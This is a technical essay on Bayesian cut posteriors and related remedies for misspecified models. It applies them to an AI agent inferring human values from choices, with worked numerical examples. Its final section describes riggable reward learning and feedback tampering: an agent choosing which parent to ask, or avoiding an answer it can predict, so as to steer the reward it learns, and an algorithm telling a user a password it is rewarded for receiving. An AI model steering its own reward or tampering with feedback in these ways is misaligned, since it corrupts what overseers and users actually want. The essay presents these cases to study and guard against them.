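Comparing more sources can also help. Jacob and colleagues simulated 30 studies, one of which had a very different average, and scored how well the cut and full posteriors predicted each study from the other 29. The cut posterior did clearly better on the unusual study and about equally well on the rest, which identified that study as the source of the problem. This works when most of the studies are sound. If they all share the same fault, their results agree and the comparison does not reveal it.

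## One biased-data problem under all three remedies

Bayarri, Berger and Liu devised a small problem about biased data to show how a suspect source can mislead an analysis, and Jacob and colleagues later reused it. The version here uses round numbers so that readers can work out every result by hand.

An analyst wants to estimate a quantity φ, whose true value is 0. An unbiased instrument gives 100 readings (Z) that average exactly 0. A second source gives 1,000 readings (Y) that average exactly 1, because it reads too high by θ = 1. Every reading has known variance 1, and the prior for φ is flat. The analyst allows for bias in the second source but underestimates it, giving θ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The true bias is therefore ten prior standard deviations from zero.

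### The arithmetic

When all the distributions are normal, the calculations are easiest in terms of *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. The precisions of independent pieces of evidence about φ add up, and the combined estimate is the average of the separate estimates, weighted by precision.

The instrument's average has variance 1/100, so Z contributes a precision of 100. The second source's average differs from φ because of sampling error, with variance 1/1,000, and the bias, with prior variance 1/100. These variances add up to 0.011, so Y contributes a precision of 90.9. The full posterior therefore has precision 190.9, mean 90.9/190.9 = 0.48 and standard deviation 1/√190.9 = 0.072.

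Raising the likelihood of Z to a power a and that of Y to a power b changes the two precisions to

$$w_Z = 100a, \qquad w_Y = \left(\frac{1}{1000\,b}+\frac{1}{100}\right)^{-1},$$

and the estimate of φ becomes w_Y/(w_Z + w_Y), with standard deviation 1/√(w_Z + w_Y). The full posterior has a = b = 1, and the cut posterior has a = 1 and b = 0. Bagging uses the full posterior's precisions and adds a further variance. In the last two rows of the table, θ is fitted to Y at full strength once φ has its distribution.

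| Method | Precision from Z | Precision from Y | Estimate of φ (truth 0) | Standard deviation | Estimate of θ (truth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 100 | 90.9 | 0.48 | 0.072 | 0.48 |
| Bagged within each source, M = n | 100 | 90.9 | 0.48 | 0.091 | 0.48 |
| Both likelihoods to the power 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.129 | 0.08 |
| Only Y's likelihood to the power 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.83 |
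| Cut posterior | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.91 |

The full posterior is wrong by 6.6 of its own standard deviations. The two sources disagree by 1, and in the model this must come from some mixture of error in the instrument's average and bias in the second source. The prior for θ has the same standard deviation as the instrument's average, 0.1, so the model gives the two explanations equal weight and divides the disagreement almost evenly between φ and θ. More readings from the second source would not help, since even an unlimited number would give an estimate of 0.5 for φ. With 10,000 readings from the instrument, the estimate would fall to 0.009, but an analyst with that many good readings would have little need for the second source.

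### Bagging widens the posterior without moving it

To bag this posterior, the analyst resamples the two sources separately. The estimate of φ is 0.524 times the instrument's average plus 0.476 times the second source's average, so across resampled datasets it has variance

$$\frac{0.524^2}{100}+\frac{0.476^2}{1000} = 0.0030.$$

Adding the full posterior's variance, 0.0052, gives 0.0082, or a standard deviation of 0.091. The true value is still 5.3 standard deviations from the centre, because every resampled version of Y also averages about 1.

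The mismatch index does not help either. Its basic form is −0.28, which suggests that the full posterior is a little too wide. This is correct by the standard of reproducibility. The estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.055 across repeated datasets from the same two sources, so two teams would nearly always publish overlapping intervals. But both intervals would be around 0.48 and exclude the true value.

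### Tempering everything makes the estimate worse

If α is about 122, coarsening raises both likelihoods for these 1,100 readings to the power 0.1. The estimate of φ moves from 0.48 to 0.83, further from the truth. The standard deviation also grows, but the truth is still 6.5 standard deviations from the estimate.

The power cuts the instrument's precision from 100 to 10. It cuts the second source's precision only from 90.9 to 50, because most of that source's uncertainty comes from the prior for θ, which the power does not affect. A smaller power would do more harm, because with the same power ζ on both likelihoods the estimate is 10/(11 + 10ζ), which rises towards 0.91 as ζ goes to zero.

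Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, attribute the misspecification in their version of this problem to the poorly chosen prior. Raising the likelihood to a power below 1 strengthens the priors relative to the data, including the prior for θ, which is the only wrong assumption here. If the analyst also raised the prior for θ to the power 0.1, the estimate would stay at 0.48 and the standard deviation would grow to 0.23, so the truth would be about two standard deviations from the estimate.

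Coarsening was designed for data that differ slightly from what the model would produce. These data do not have that fault, because a normal distribution with variance 1 describes each source perfectly.

### Tempering only the suspect source

Jacob and colleagues mention the option of raising each source's likelihood to its own power, so that a more suspect module counts for less. This works much better, but the power has to be very small. With a power of 0.1 on Y alone, the estimate of φ is still 0.33. With a power of 0.01, the 1,000 readings count as ten, and the estimate is 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.096, which is compatible with the truth.

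It is hard to see how the analyst would arrive at 0.01. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* proposes setting a separate learning rate for each module by comparing J and I, the two quantities used to compute the sandwich variance. In this problem both equal 1 for the second source, because its readings scatter exactly as the model assumes. The rule therefore gives a learning rate of 1, which means no tempering.

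The power can also be interpreted through the tolerance behind coarsening. A shift of ε between two normal distributions with variance 1 has relative entropy ε²/2. A power of 0.01 on 1,000 readings corresponds to α of about 10, or an expected shift of about 0.45. An analyst who expected a shift that large would not have chosen a prior for θ with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Refitting θ to all of Y, as in a partial cut, raises the estimated bias from 0.08 to 0.83.

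### The cut recovers both quantities

The cut posterior for φ uses only the instrument, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.1. The second source is then used to estimate the bias θ given φ. Its 1,000 readings give an estimate of 1, and the prior has the weight of 100 readings centered on 0, so the posterior mean of θ is 1,000/1,100 = 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.096. The true bias is within one standard deviation of this mean.

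Jacob and colleagues tested whether their predictive scores would favor the cut here. They simulated one dataset with the same sample sizes, true bias and prior for θ, but gave φ a standard normal prior. The instrument's readings averaged 0.06 and the second source's averaged 1.04. The trusted module alone scored −144.5 for predicting the instrument's readings and the full model scored −165.0, so adding the second source made those readings about 800 million times less probable. Predictions from the prior for φ, made without learning from any data, scored −151.4, which was also better than the full model.

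The ranking was reversed on the second source's readings, where the full model scored −1,423 and the cut −1,443, because the full model could move φ towards those readings. The rule still selects the cut because it uses only the instrument's readings to choose the distribution for φ.

A wider prior for θ would also have solved the problem. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the full posterior would be centered at 0.99 for θ and at 0.01 for φ, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for φ, nearly the same as the cut gives. Yu and colleagues report, citing the original paper, that biased data add little to the estimate of φ when the bias is large. Under a wide prior, ordinary Bayesian inference already gives those data little weight in estimating φ. A cut is more useful when the analyst does not know which prior to widen.

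Under the analyst's model, the difference between the two averages should have a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/1,000 + 1/100) = 0.145, so a difference of 1 is 6.9 standard deviations from zero. Something in the model is clearly wrong, but this check does not show what.

### When the trusted instrument is the faulty one

Now suppose φ is still 0, but the good instrument reads 1 too high and the second source is sound. The instrument averages 1 and the second source averages 0. The analyst has the same model and trusts the same module as before.

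The cut posterior for φ is now centered at 1, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 as when its estimate was right. The estimate of θ is −0.91, so the analyst would conclude that the unbiased source reads almost a full unit too low.

The ranking of the methods reverses too. Tempering only the second source gives 0.92, and the full and bagged posteriors give 0.52. Tempering both likelihoods was the worst method before but is now the best, giving 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.129, so the truth is 1.3 standard deviations away. This is luck, since the method gives more weight to the second source in both cases and that source now happens to be right.

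As with the two thermometers, the data do not show which source is wrong. The conflict is 6.9 standard deviations whether the second source or the instrument is biased. The mixture of cut and full posteriors from *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* gives the full posterior a weight of 0.02 in either case, so it estimates φ as 0.01 when the second source is biased and as 0.99 when the instrument is.

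The noise assumed in the trusted module can also be wrong. Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob (2021), in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, derive the large-sample shape of the cut posterior and show that its intervals for φ have the right coverage if the first module's I and J are equal, however wrong the second module is. If the instrument is unbiased but its readings have variance 4 rather than the assumed 1, the cut posterior's standard deviation remains 0.1 when it should be 0.2, and its 95 percent intervals contain φ only 67 percent of the time.

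Resampling can repair this fault, though not a bias. The posterior bootstrap of Pompe and colleagues gives the correct spread in large samples, 0.2 for φ in this example. Bagging the trusted module's posterior before fitting the second module would give 0.22. So an analyst can usefully combine a cut with resampling.

### The price of cutting when nothing is wrong

If neither source is biased, both average 0, and the full and cut posteriors are both centred on the truth. Cutting reduces the precision from 190.9 to 100, a 48 percent loss equivalent to 91 readings from the good instrument, and raises the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.1. Liu and Goudie found the same trade-off in a simulation. With a fixed bias in one direction, the standard estimates all missed on the same side, while the cut estimates were spread evenly around the truth. Without a bias, the standard estimates varied less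 than the cut estimates.

Cutting makes the estimate less accurate when the bias θ is small. Across repeated datasets, the centre of the full posterior has an expected squared error of 0.227θ² + 0.003, compared with 0.01 for the cut posterior. The full posterior is therefore more accurate if the bias is below about 0.18, nearly twice the standard deviation of the analyst's prior. In this range, the mixture avoids much of the loss of accuracy from cutting. With no bias, its formula would select the full posterior outright in about five datasets out of six.

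The disadvantage of cutting is greater when the trusted data are poor. Carmona and Nicholls simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 25 trusted readings with standard deviation 2 and 50 biased readings with standard deviation 1. The bias was again 1, but its prior had a standard deviation of 0.5. The cut posterior had a smaller squared error for φ than the full posterior in 61.7 percent of the datasets. However, the exact formulas give a slightly larger average squared error for a draw from the cut posterior, 0.32 compared with 0.30, so the cut posterior did worse by a wider margin, on average, than it did better.

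A partial cut had a smaller error for φ than the full cut in 46 percent of these datasets and a larger error in 0.2 percent. In the rest, the best choice was the full cut. But Carmona and Nicholls chose the influence parameter for each dataset by calculating how well each value would predict new data from the true process. Analysts with real data have to estimate that accuracy, so they should expect a smaller advantage.

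### What each remedy treats and what it requires

| Remedy | Harm it treats | What the analyst must supply in advance | What it leaves uncorrected here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsening, with one power for all the data | Tiny misfits that decide between hypotheses or models in large samples | The size of the likely perturbation (α) and a way to measure it | The bad prior for θ, which gains influence |
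| Bagging | Posteriors of the wrong width, and unstable probabilities for competing models | The size of the resampled datasets (M), and which observations can be resampled independently | The wrong centre, which every resampled dataset shares |
| Cut | Errors that spread from a suspect module to a trusted one | Which module to trust | Any error in the trusted instrument |
| Partial cut, or tempering only the suspect module | The same spread of errors, when the suspect module is still accurate enough to be useful | Which module to trust, and either a degree of influence or a criterion for choosing it | Any error in the trusted instrument, and some of the second source's bias |

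## Human judgment as the suspect module

An AI agent that works for people has to learn what the world is like and what the people want. It can learn the facts, φ, from sensor data Z, such as camera images or traffic reports. No sensor measures people's values, θ, so the agent infers them from human behaviour Y, such as choices or ratings. To do this, it needs a *human model*, p(Y | θ, φ), which gives the probability of each choice for given values and facts. The model includes the facts because the same choice can reflect different values in different circumstances. A driver who avoids a road because it is closed may still prefer it when it is open.

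The agent's *world model*, which links φ to Z, is therefore the trusted module of the earlier sections, and its human model is the suspect one. Feedback from people's choices to the agent's beliefs about the facts can be useful. For example, drivers who turn around may have seen an obstacle that no sensor reported. But this feedback misleads the agent if the human model is wrong.

### The noisily rational model

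Most methods for learning values from behaviour assume that people tend to choose the better option but make random mistakes. In this *noisily rational* model, the probability that a person chooses option a is

$$P(a \mid \theta,\varphi) = \frac{e^{\beta\,U(a;\,\theta,\varphi)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,U(a';\,\theta,\varphi)}}.$$

U(a; θ, φ) is the utility of a to someone with values θ when the facts are φ, and β measures how consistently people choose the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference in utility. If β is 2, people choose an option that is better by 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and one that is better by 3 with probability 0.998.

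Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two fields arrived at this formula separately. Economists derive it by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, but that their utilities include random components an observer cannot see. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function, a numerical description of someone's goals, from behaviour. Its researchers get the same probabilities by assuming that people value some randomness in their choices for its own sake. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the formula is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of possible answers.

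The model is useful in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

A wrong β does little harm because it leaves the order of people's preferences unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that β and U enter the formula only as a product, so a learner that assumes half the correct β infers utilities twice as large as they should be. But the model also assumes that people's mistakes are independent and that people know the facts φ.

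### How people depart from the model

Psychologists have found many systematic mistakes in human judgment. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

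People's preferences can also change as an event approaches. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. Psychologists call this pattern *hyperbolic discounting*.

In a simulation, Steinhardt and Evans show how this can mislead a learner. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers from her behavior how much she values finishing. After she has put the task off for six days, it assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she does the work, the learner attributes the whole sequence to random noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began.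 A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

False beliefs cause similar errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, observed a false belief in ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their play. If it assumes skilled play, it will tend to place the pad too close to the crash sites.

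### What a wrong human model costs

A model of a person can predict behaviour well and still get the person's values wrong. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, explains that models are fitted to predict the data, but values are *latent variables*, which the data never show directly. Good predictions lead to the right values in large samples if the model is correct, but if it is wrong, the inferred values can shift to make up for whatever the model leaves out. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly, and may predict better than one that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong.

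Hong and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a nearly correct human model does not give nearly correct values. For any problem with continuous actions, any dataset and any limit on the model's error, however small, they construct a person whose behaviour stays within the limit but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible value. They make the person much more likely to take almost exactly the observed actions, but only under certain rewards. The affected ranges of actions are so narrow that this hardly changes the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour, but it determines which reward best explains the data.

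Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived and also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose that, as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability always curves downwards by at least an amount c, under both the real behaviour π\* and the assumed behaviour π̃. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

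where θ\* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the learner's estimate, and the right-hand side averages over the situations that people encounter. Better human models then guarantee better estimates. For false beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes, the average divergence is at most 2|A|R_max Δ/(1−γ)². Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, Δ the largest error in the beliefs, and γ the *discount factor*, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. This limit can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.9, it is 1,000Δ.

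The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In three simulated grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue to a goal whose higher value the learner had to infer. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. When the simulated people slightly underestimated this chance, or slightly undervalued later rewards, the learner's errors were small. In Lunar Lander, the learner's estimates improved as its human model matched the ten players' behaviour more closely. But the reward was a single number, and Hong and colleagues improved the human model by mixing in a policy trained to imitate the same players, so the experiment shows that a better model helps but not how to find one when the values are unknown.

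Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in a model of human behavior are harmless with unlimited data. If the learner only needs to know which actions are best in the environment it observed, the noisily rational model works for anyone who takes the best action most often and every other action occasionally. If the learner needs to rank all courses of action correctly, the only harmless error in that model is a wrong β. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. Drivers with an outdated map fail even the first condition, because they are most likely to choose the worse route.

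The discount factor γ matters because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For any function Φ of the situation, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from situation s to s′ does not change which actions are best, because the discounted additions sum to an amount that depends only on the starting situation. With a different γ, the additions no longer cancel in this way, so a learner that assumes the wrong γ can infer a reward that favours the wrong actions. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in γ to have small effects, but they did not analyze that case.

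The agent's own mistakes about the facts also affect its estimate of people's values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers learners that see only part of a situation. Their errors about the unseen part add a term to the error in the learned reward, on top of the usual sampling error.

### Three drivers with an outdated map

A small example shows what the three remedies do with a shared human error. A road is open, but three people with the same outdated map believe it is blocked and take a detour. The agent watches them and assumes they know whether the road is open. Before seeing their choices, but after taking its sensor evidence into account, it gives a probability of 0.1 that the road is blocked and, independently, 0.1 that people simply like the detour.

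The agent uses the noisily rational model with β = 2. If the road is open, it is better than the detour by 1 for most people, but people who like the detour prefer the detour by 1. If the road is blocked, the detour is better by 3 for everyone. The probability that all three take the detour is then

- 0.12³ = 0.0017 if the road is open and people do not like the detour;
- 0.88³ = 0.68 if the road is open and people like the detour;
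- 0.998³ = 0.99 if the road is blocked.

In truth the road is open and nobody likes the detour, so both probabilities in the table should be low.

| Method | Road is blocked | People like the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choices | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Full posterior | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Bagged posterior | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Choices tempered to the power 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Partial cut, γ = 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
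| Cut posterior | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The full posterior divides the error between the facts and the values. Bagging changes nothing, because every resample of three identical choices contains the same three choices. An analyst who knew about the shared map could treat the three choices as one, which would lower the full posterior's probabilities to 0.36 and 0.32, but the agent does not know about the map.

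The cut protects the agent's belief about the road, but the agent still has to explain three detours on a road that is probably open. If the road is open, its model allows only two explanations. Three random mistakes would produce the detours with probability 0.0017, and a liking for the detour would produce them with probability 0.68. The probability of a liking then rises from 0.1 to 0.98. If the road is blocked, the agent learns nothing about preferences from the choices, and the probability stays at 0.1. Averaged over both cases, the probability of a liking is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.89.

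The cut thus moves the error from the facts to the values, because the model has no parameter for whether drivers are misinformed. The contrast grows with more drivers using the same map. With 30 of them, the full posterior gives a probability of 0.98 that the road is blocked and 0.12 that people like the detour, because a blockage explains perfect agreement better than a mild preference does. The cut gives 0.10 and 0.91, so it is nearly right about the road but badly wrong about the people, the opposite of the full posterior.

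Tempering keeps both errors small by discounting most of the evidence. It would give the same 0.16 if the road really were blocked and the three drivers knew it. With the power fixed at 0.1, 30 misinformed drivers would bring the probabilities back to 0.61 and 0.44. Coarsening would keep them low, but a power of 0.1 for three choices requires α = 1/3, and with that α even a million choices would count for less than one.

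The partial cut estimates people's values almost as badly as the full cut does. Refitting θ to all the data helped in the earlier problem with biased readings because θ stood for the bias itself. Here θ stands for people's values, so refitting puts the bias into the estimate of those values.

### Adding a parameter for human error

The obvious repair is to let the agent consider that the drivers may be misinformed. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.1, independent of the rest, to the possibility that all the drivers believe the road is blocked whether or not it is. Misinformed drivers then take the detour with probability 0.998.

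| Method, with the added parameter | Road is blocked | People like the detour | Drivers are misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Cut posterior | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The repair more than halves the cut's error about values, from 0.89 to 0.41, but its success depends on the prior probability of misinformation. The cut gives a probability of 0.79 that people like the detour when that prior is 0.01, and 0.15 when it is 0.5.

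More choices help only if the competing explanations predict different behaviour. In the example they do, because people who like the detour still take the road 12 percent of the time, while misinformed drivers almost never do. With 30 drivers, the cut's probability that people like the detour falls to 0.12. If people who like the detour preferred it by 3 instead of 1, they would behave exactly like misinformed drivers, and the cut's probability for each explanation would stay near 0.48 however many choices the agent saw.

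A simpler repair is to lower β, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes for judgments that cognitive biases are likely to distort. With β = 0.2, the full posterior gives a probability of 0.23 that the road is blocked and 0.15 that people like the detour. But a lower β treats the drivers' shared error as independent noise, so with 30 misinformed drivers and the same β, the full posterior gives 0.99 that the road is blocked, and the cut gives 0.89 that people like the detour.

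Evans and colleagues tested the more ambitious repair of inferring a person's beliefs, biases and preferences together. In one of their examples, a person eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. Under a noisily rational model, these choices imply that the person prefers doughnuts. Their model, which also allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café but sometimes gives in on the way.

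They then asked 120 people to rate explanations for similar paths on a map, and these people also favoured explanations involving temptation. The characters on the map were fictional, so the experiment could show that the model's conclusions match people's, but not that its conclusions are true.

### Why choices alone may not be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour can never settle the matter without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer who knows the person's behaviour perfectly still knows only the combined result, p(R). For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Three such pairs are especially simple:

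- a person with no preferences whose planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward;
- a perfectly rational person who values exactly the actions they take;
- a perfectly anti-rational person who hates exactly the actions they take.

The noisily rational formula contains a version of the last pair. Changing the sign of both β and U leaves their product unchanged, so drivers who dislike the detour but tend to choose what they dislike would behave exactly like drivers who enjoy it.

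When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. In any reasonable programming language, the programs for the three pairs above are nearly as short as any explanation can be, because a program that describes the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce each pair. Reversing the signs of a realistic planner and its reward also adds very little to the program's length. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what people want from its exact opposite. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of human bias would be much longer than the degenerate pairs.

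This is consistent with the work of Hong and colleagues, who assume that the real human model would identify the right reward and then study what happens when the learner's model is slightly off. Their result gives a reason to improve human models, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that behaviour alone cannot show which model is an improvement.

The problem remains even if people are rational and only their beliefs are in question. In Rawat and Rust's example with ten situations and two actions, behaviour provides ten independent choice probabilities, but a full description of the person has 211 unknowns, 200 of which are beliefs about what each action leads to. Economists usually settle these beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The agent in the road example made the same assumption.

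In simple bets, beliefs and utilities are hard to separate because expected utility multiplies them. A 50 percent chance of something worth 6 has the same expected utility as a 30 percent chance of something worth 10. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that choices under uncertainty can therefore reveal expected utilities precisely but beliefs and utilities only vaguely.

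Some results are more positive but need additional structure. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much effort to spend gathering information. In a benchmark case without unobserved differences between people, an analyst who knows all their utilities can recover their prior beliefs, even if these are wrong. However, an analyst who does not know the beliefs can recover only some features of one of the utilities.

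*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) examines experiments in which people used evidence to choose between two possibilities. Under its model, an analyst can in theory identify the participants' beliefs from enough choices, but in practice it can be hard to rule out that the participants reason correctly but choose noisily.

### Evidence that can separate values from errors

Watching more of the same choices may not help, so the agent needs a different kind of evidence. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a user with confirmation bias can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. As its title suggests, the agent can get this evidence by changing the user's situation instead of only observing it.

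In the road example, the agent could give the three drivers a current map. If all three then take the road, the cut model's probability that they like the detour falls from 0.41 to about 0.01. If they keep taking the detour and the road is open, the best explanation becomes that they like it. Without such help, the drivers may never discover their mistake, because nobody who takes the detour sees the open road. This limits methods that wait for people to improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, needs weaker assumptions than noisy rationality, but it infers the preferences of people who are still learning, and misinformed drivers who take the detour learn nothing about the road.

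Rawat and Rust report that observing a person in two environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways identifies the person's rewards up to a constant. The result assumes that the person understands both environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if the observer knows nothing about the person's planner, no number of environments is certain to be enough to identify the rewards.

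When people's values are already known, their behaviour can reveal their errors. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves by assuming that a server wants to win the game. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses a similar idea to learn the link between behaviour and rewards from examples, without assuming a particular human model. It requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples. If the map went out of date only after the agent had collected its examples, the agent would repeat the original mistake.

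People who rate an AI system's work may misunderstand what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes to model what raters believe happened, so that even mistaken ratings can provide information about their values. It proves that a sufficiently rich belief model, which it calls complete, can replace the true belief model for this purpose. Its examples are theoretical, and using the method would require finding a complete model for real raters.

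All of these methods rely on an assumption that behaviour cannot confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what people value, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, *normative assumptions*. They infer that people must share many of them, since people often agree about one another's motives and mistakes. Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption, and it is enough to rule out drivers who seek what they dislike. The test with the new map also assumes that the drivers read the map and believe it. If they distrust it and keep taking the detour, the agent will again mistake their false belief for a preference.

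## What a cut can and cannot protect in an acting, learning agent

Pompe and colleagues list causal inference, missing data, drug modelling and epidemiology among the many fields where statisticians cut feedback. No published work appears to apply a cut posterior to an AI agent, so using one to protect an agent's world model is an extrapolation. The statistical guarantee covers a single analysis of a fixed dataset, whereas an agent collects its own data, shares its world with the people it learns from, and acts on its conclusions.

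### Actions reopen the path

A cut stops people's choices (Y) from changing the agent's beliefs about the facts (φ) through Bayes' rule. But the agent uses its estimate of people's values (θ) to decide what to do, and its actions determine which sensor data (Z) it collects next. So an error in the human model can still affect the world model.

If the world model is correct, the damage is limited. An agent that wrongly thinks people like a detour will rarely drive on the direct road, so it learns about that road slowly. But it correctly interprets the data it does collect, so its beliefs do not settle on something false.

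This defence fails if the world model is misspecified too, because the pseudo-true parameter is the best fit to whatever data the agent collects. Suppose a car needs 5 metres to brake from 30 km/h and 45 metres from 90 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, but the world model assumes that it is proportional to speed. If a faulty human model leads the agent to drive everyone at 30 km/h, the world model will predict a braking distance of 15 metres at 90 km/h. The human ratings thus affect the estimate of φ indirectly, through their effect on which data the agent collects. Designers could collect the world model's training data under a fixed policy that ignores θ, but the agent would then learn nothing about the facts from its later work.

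The agent can also influence the evidence about values. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In their main example, a parent's advice determines whether a child will become a banker or a doctor, and the child would find rewards easier to get as a banker. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the agent's actions change which reward function it can expect to learn. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter.

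They tested this in a small grid world where money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The mother's answer counts as correct. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. A *counterfactual* agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by walking straight to the mother, whatever it actually does.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its real reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
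|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Every combination equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the standard agent can predict the answer but avoids hearing it. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided between the two careers and values the money at 5.

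A cut can make a learning process riggable, which means the agent can plan to push its own beliefs in one direction by choosing what to observe. Bayes' rule prevents this because the agent's expected posterior equals its prior whatever it decides to observe, but a cut posterior lacks this property. In the road example, the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that people like the detour. By its own model, watching three drivers and applying the cut would raise that probability to 0.18 on average. The increase comes from cases where the road is blocked and the cut attributes some of the detours to taste. The agent would therefore have a reason to watch if it earns more by serving people who like the detour, and a reason to avoid watching if it earns less.

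A cut also doesn't limit what an agent does to the people who produce Y. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that gets a reward when a user correctly enters a secret password, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter call this problem feedback tampering.

Defenders of separation can combine a cut with safeguards against tampering. The counterfactual method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, because the agent's real actions cannot change what would have happened without them. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a related method for training AI assistants, in which people judge the simulated outcome of following the assistant's advice instead of the advice itself. The world model that produces the simulation can be independent of what the assistant said, for example if the conversation is left out of its prompt.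 Both methods need good predictions of how people would act or answer. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so a designer may have to give up some ability to correct the agent.

### People are part of the world

An agent that plans routes has to predict traffic, which depends on people's choices, so its world model contains a model of people however carefully the designer separates the modules. When a camera records a car turning around, that observation is data about traffic and also evidence about what the driver wants. The designer has to decide whether the observation belongs to Z or Y.

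One possible answer is to let the world model learn how people behave and leave their values to the human model. Predicting that drivers will avoid a road does not require knowing what they value. But a world model that infers causes may take their behaviour as evidence that the road is blocked. If the drivers are mistaken, their error then enters through the trusted module, and the cut does not block it.

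Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, recommend more work on advanced AI that avoids modelling people. They are mainly concerned with models of how people evaluate things, such as models of what people approve of, which can differ from what people would want on reflection. One of their arguments is that human judgment is a better check on a system that has not learned to satisfy it, just as a test measures a student's knowledge better if the student has not studied past tests.

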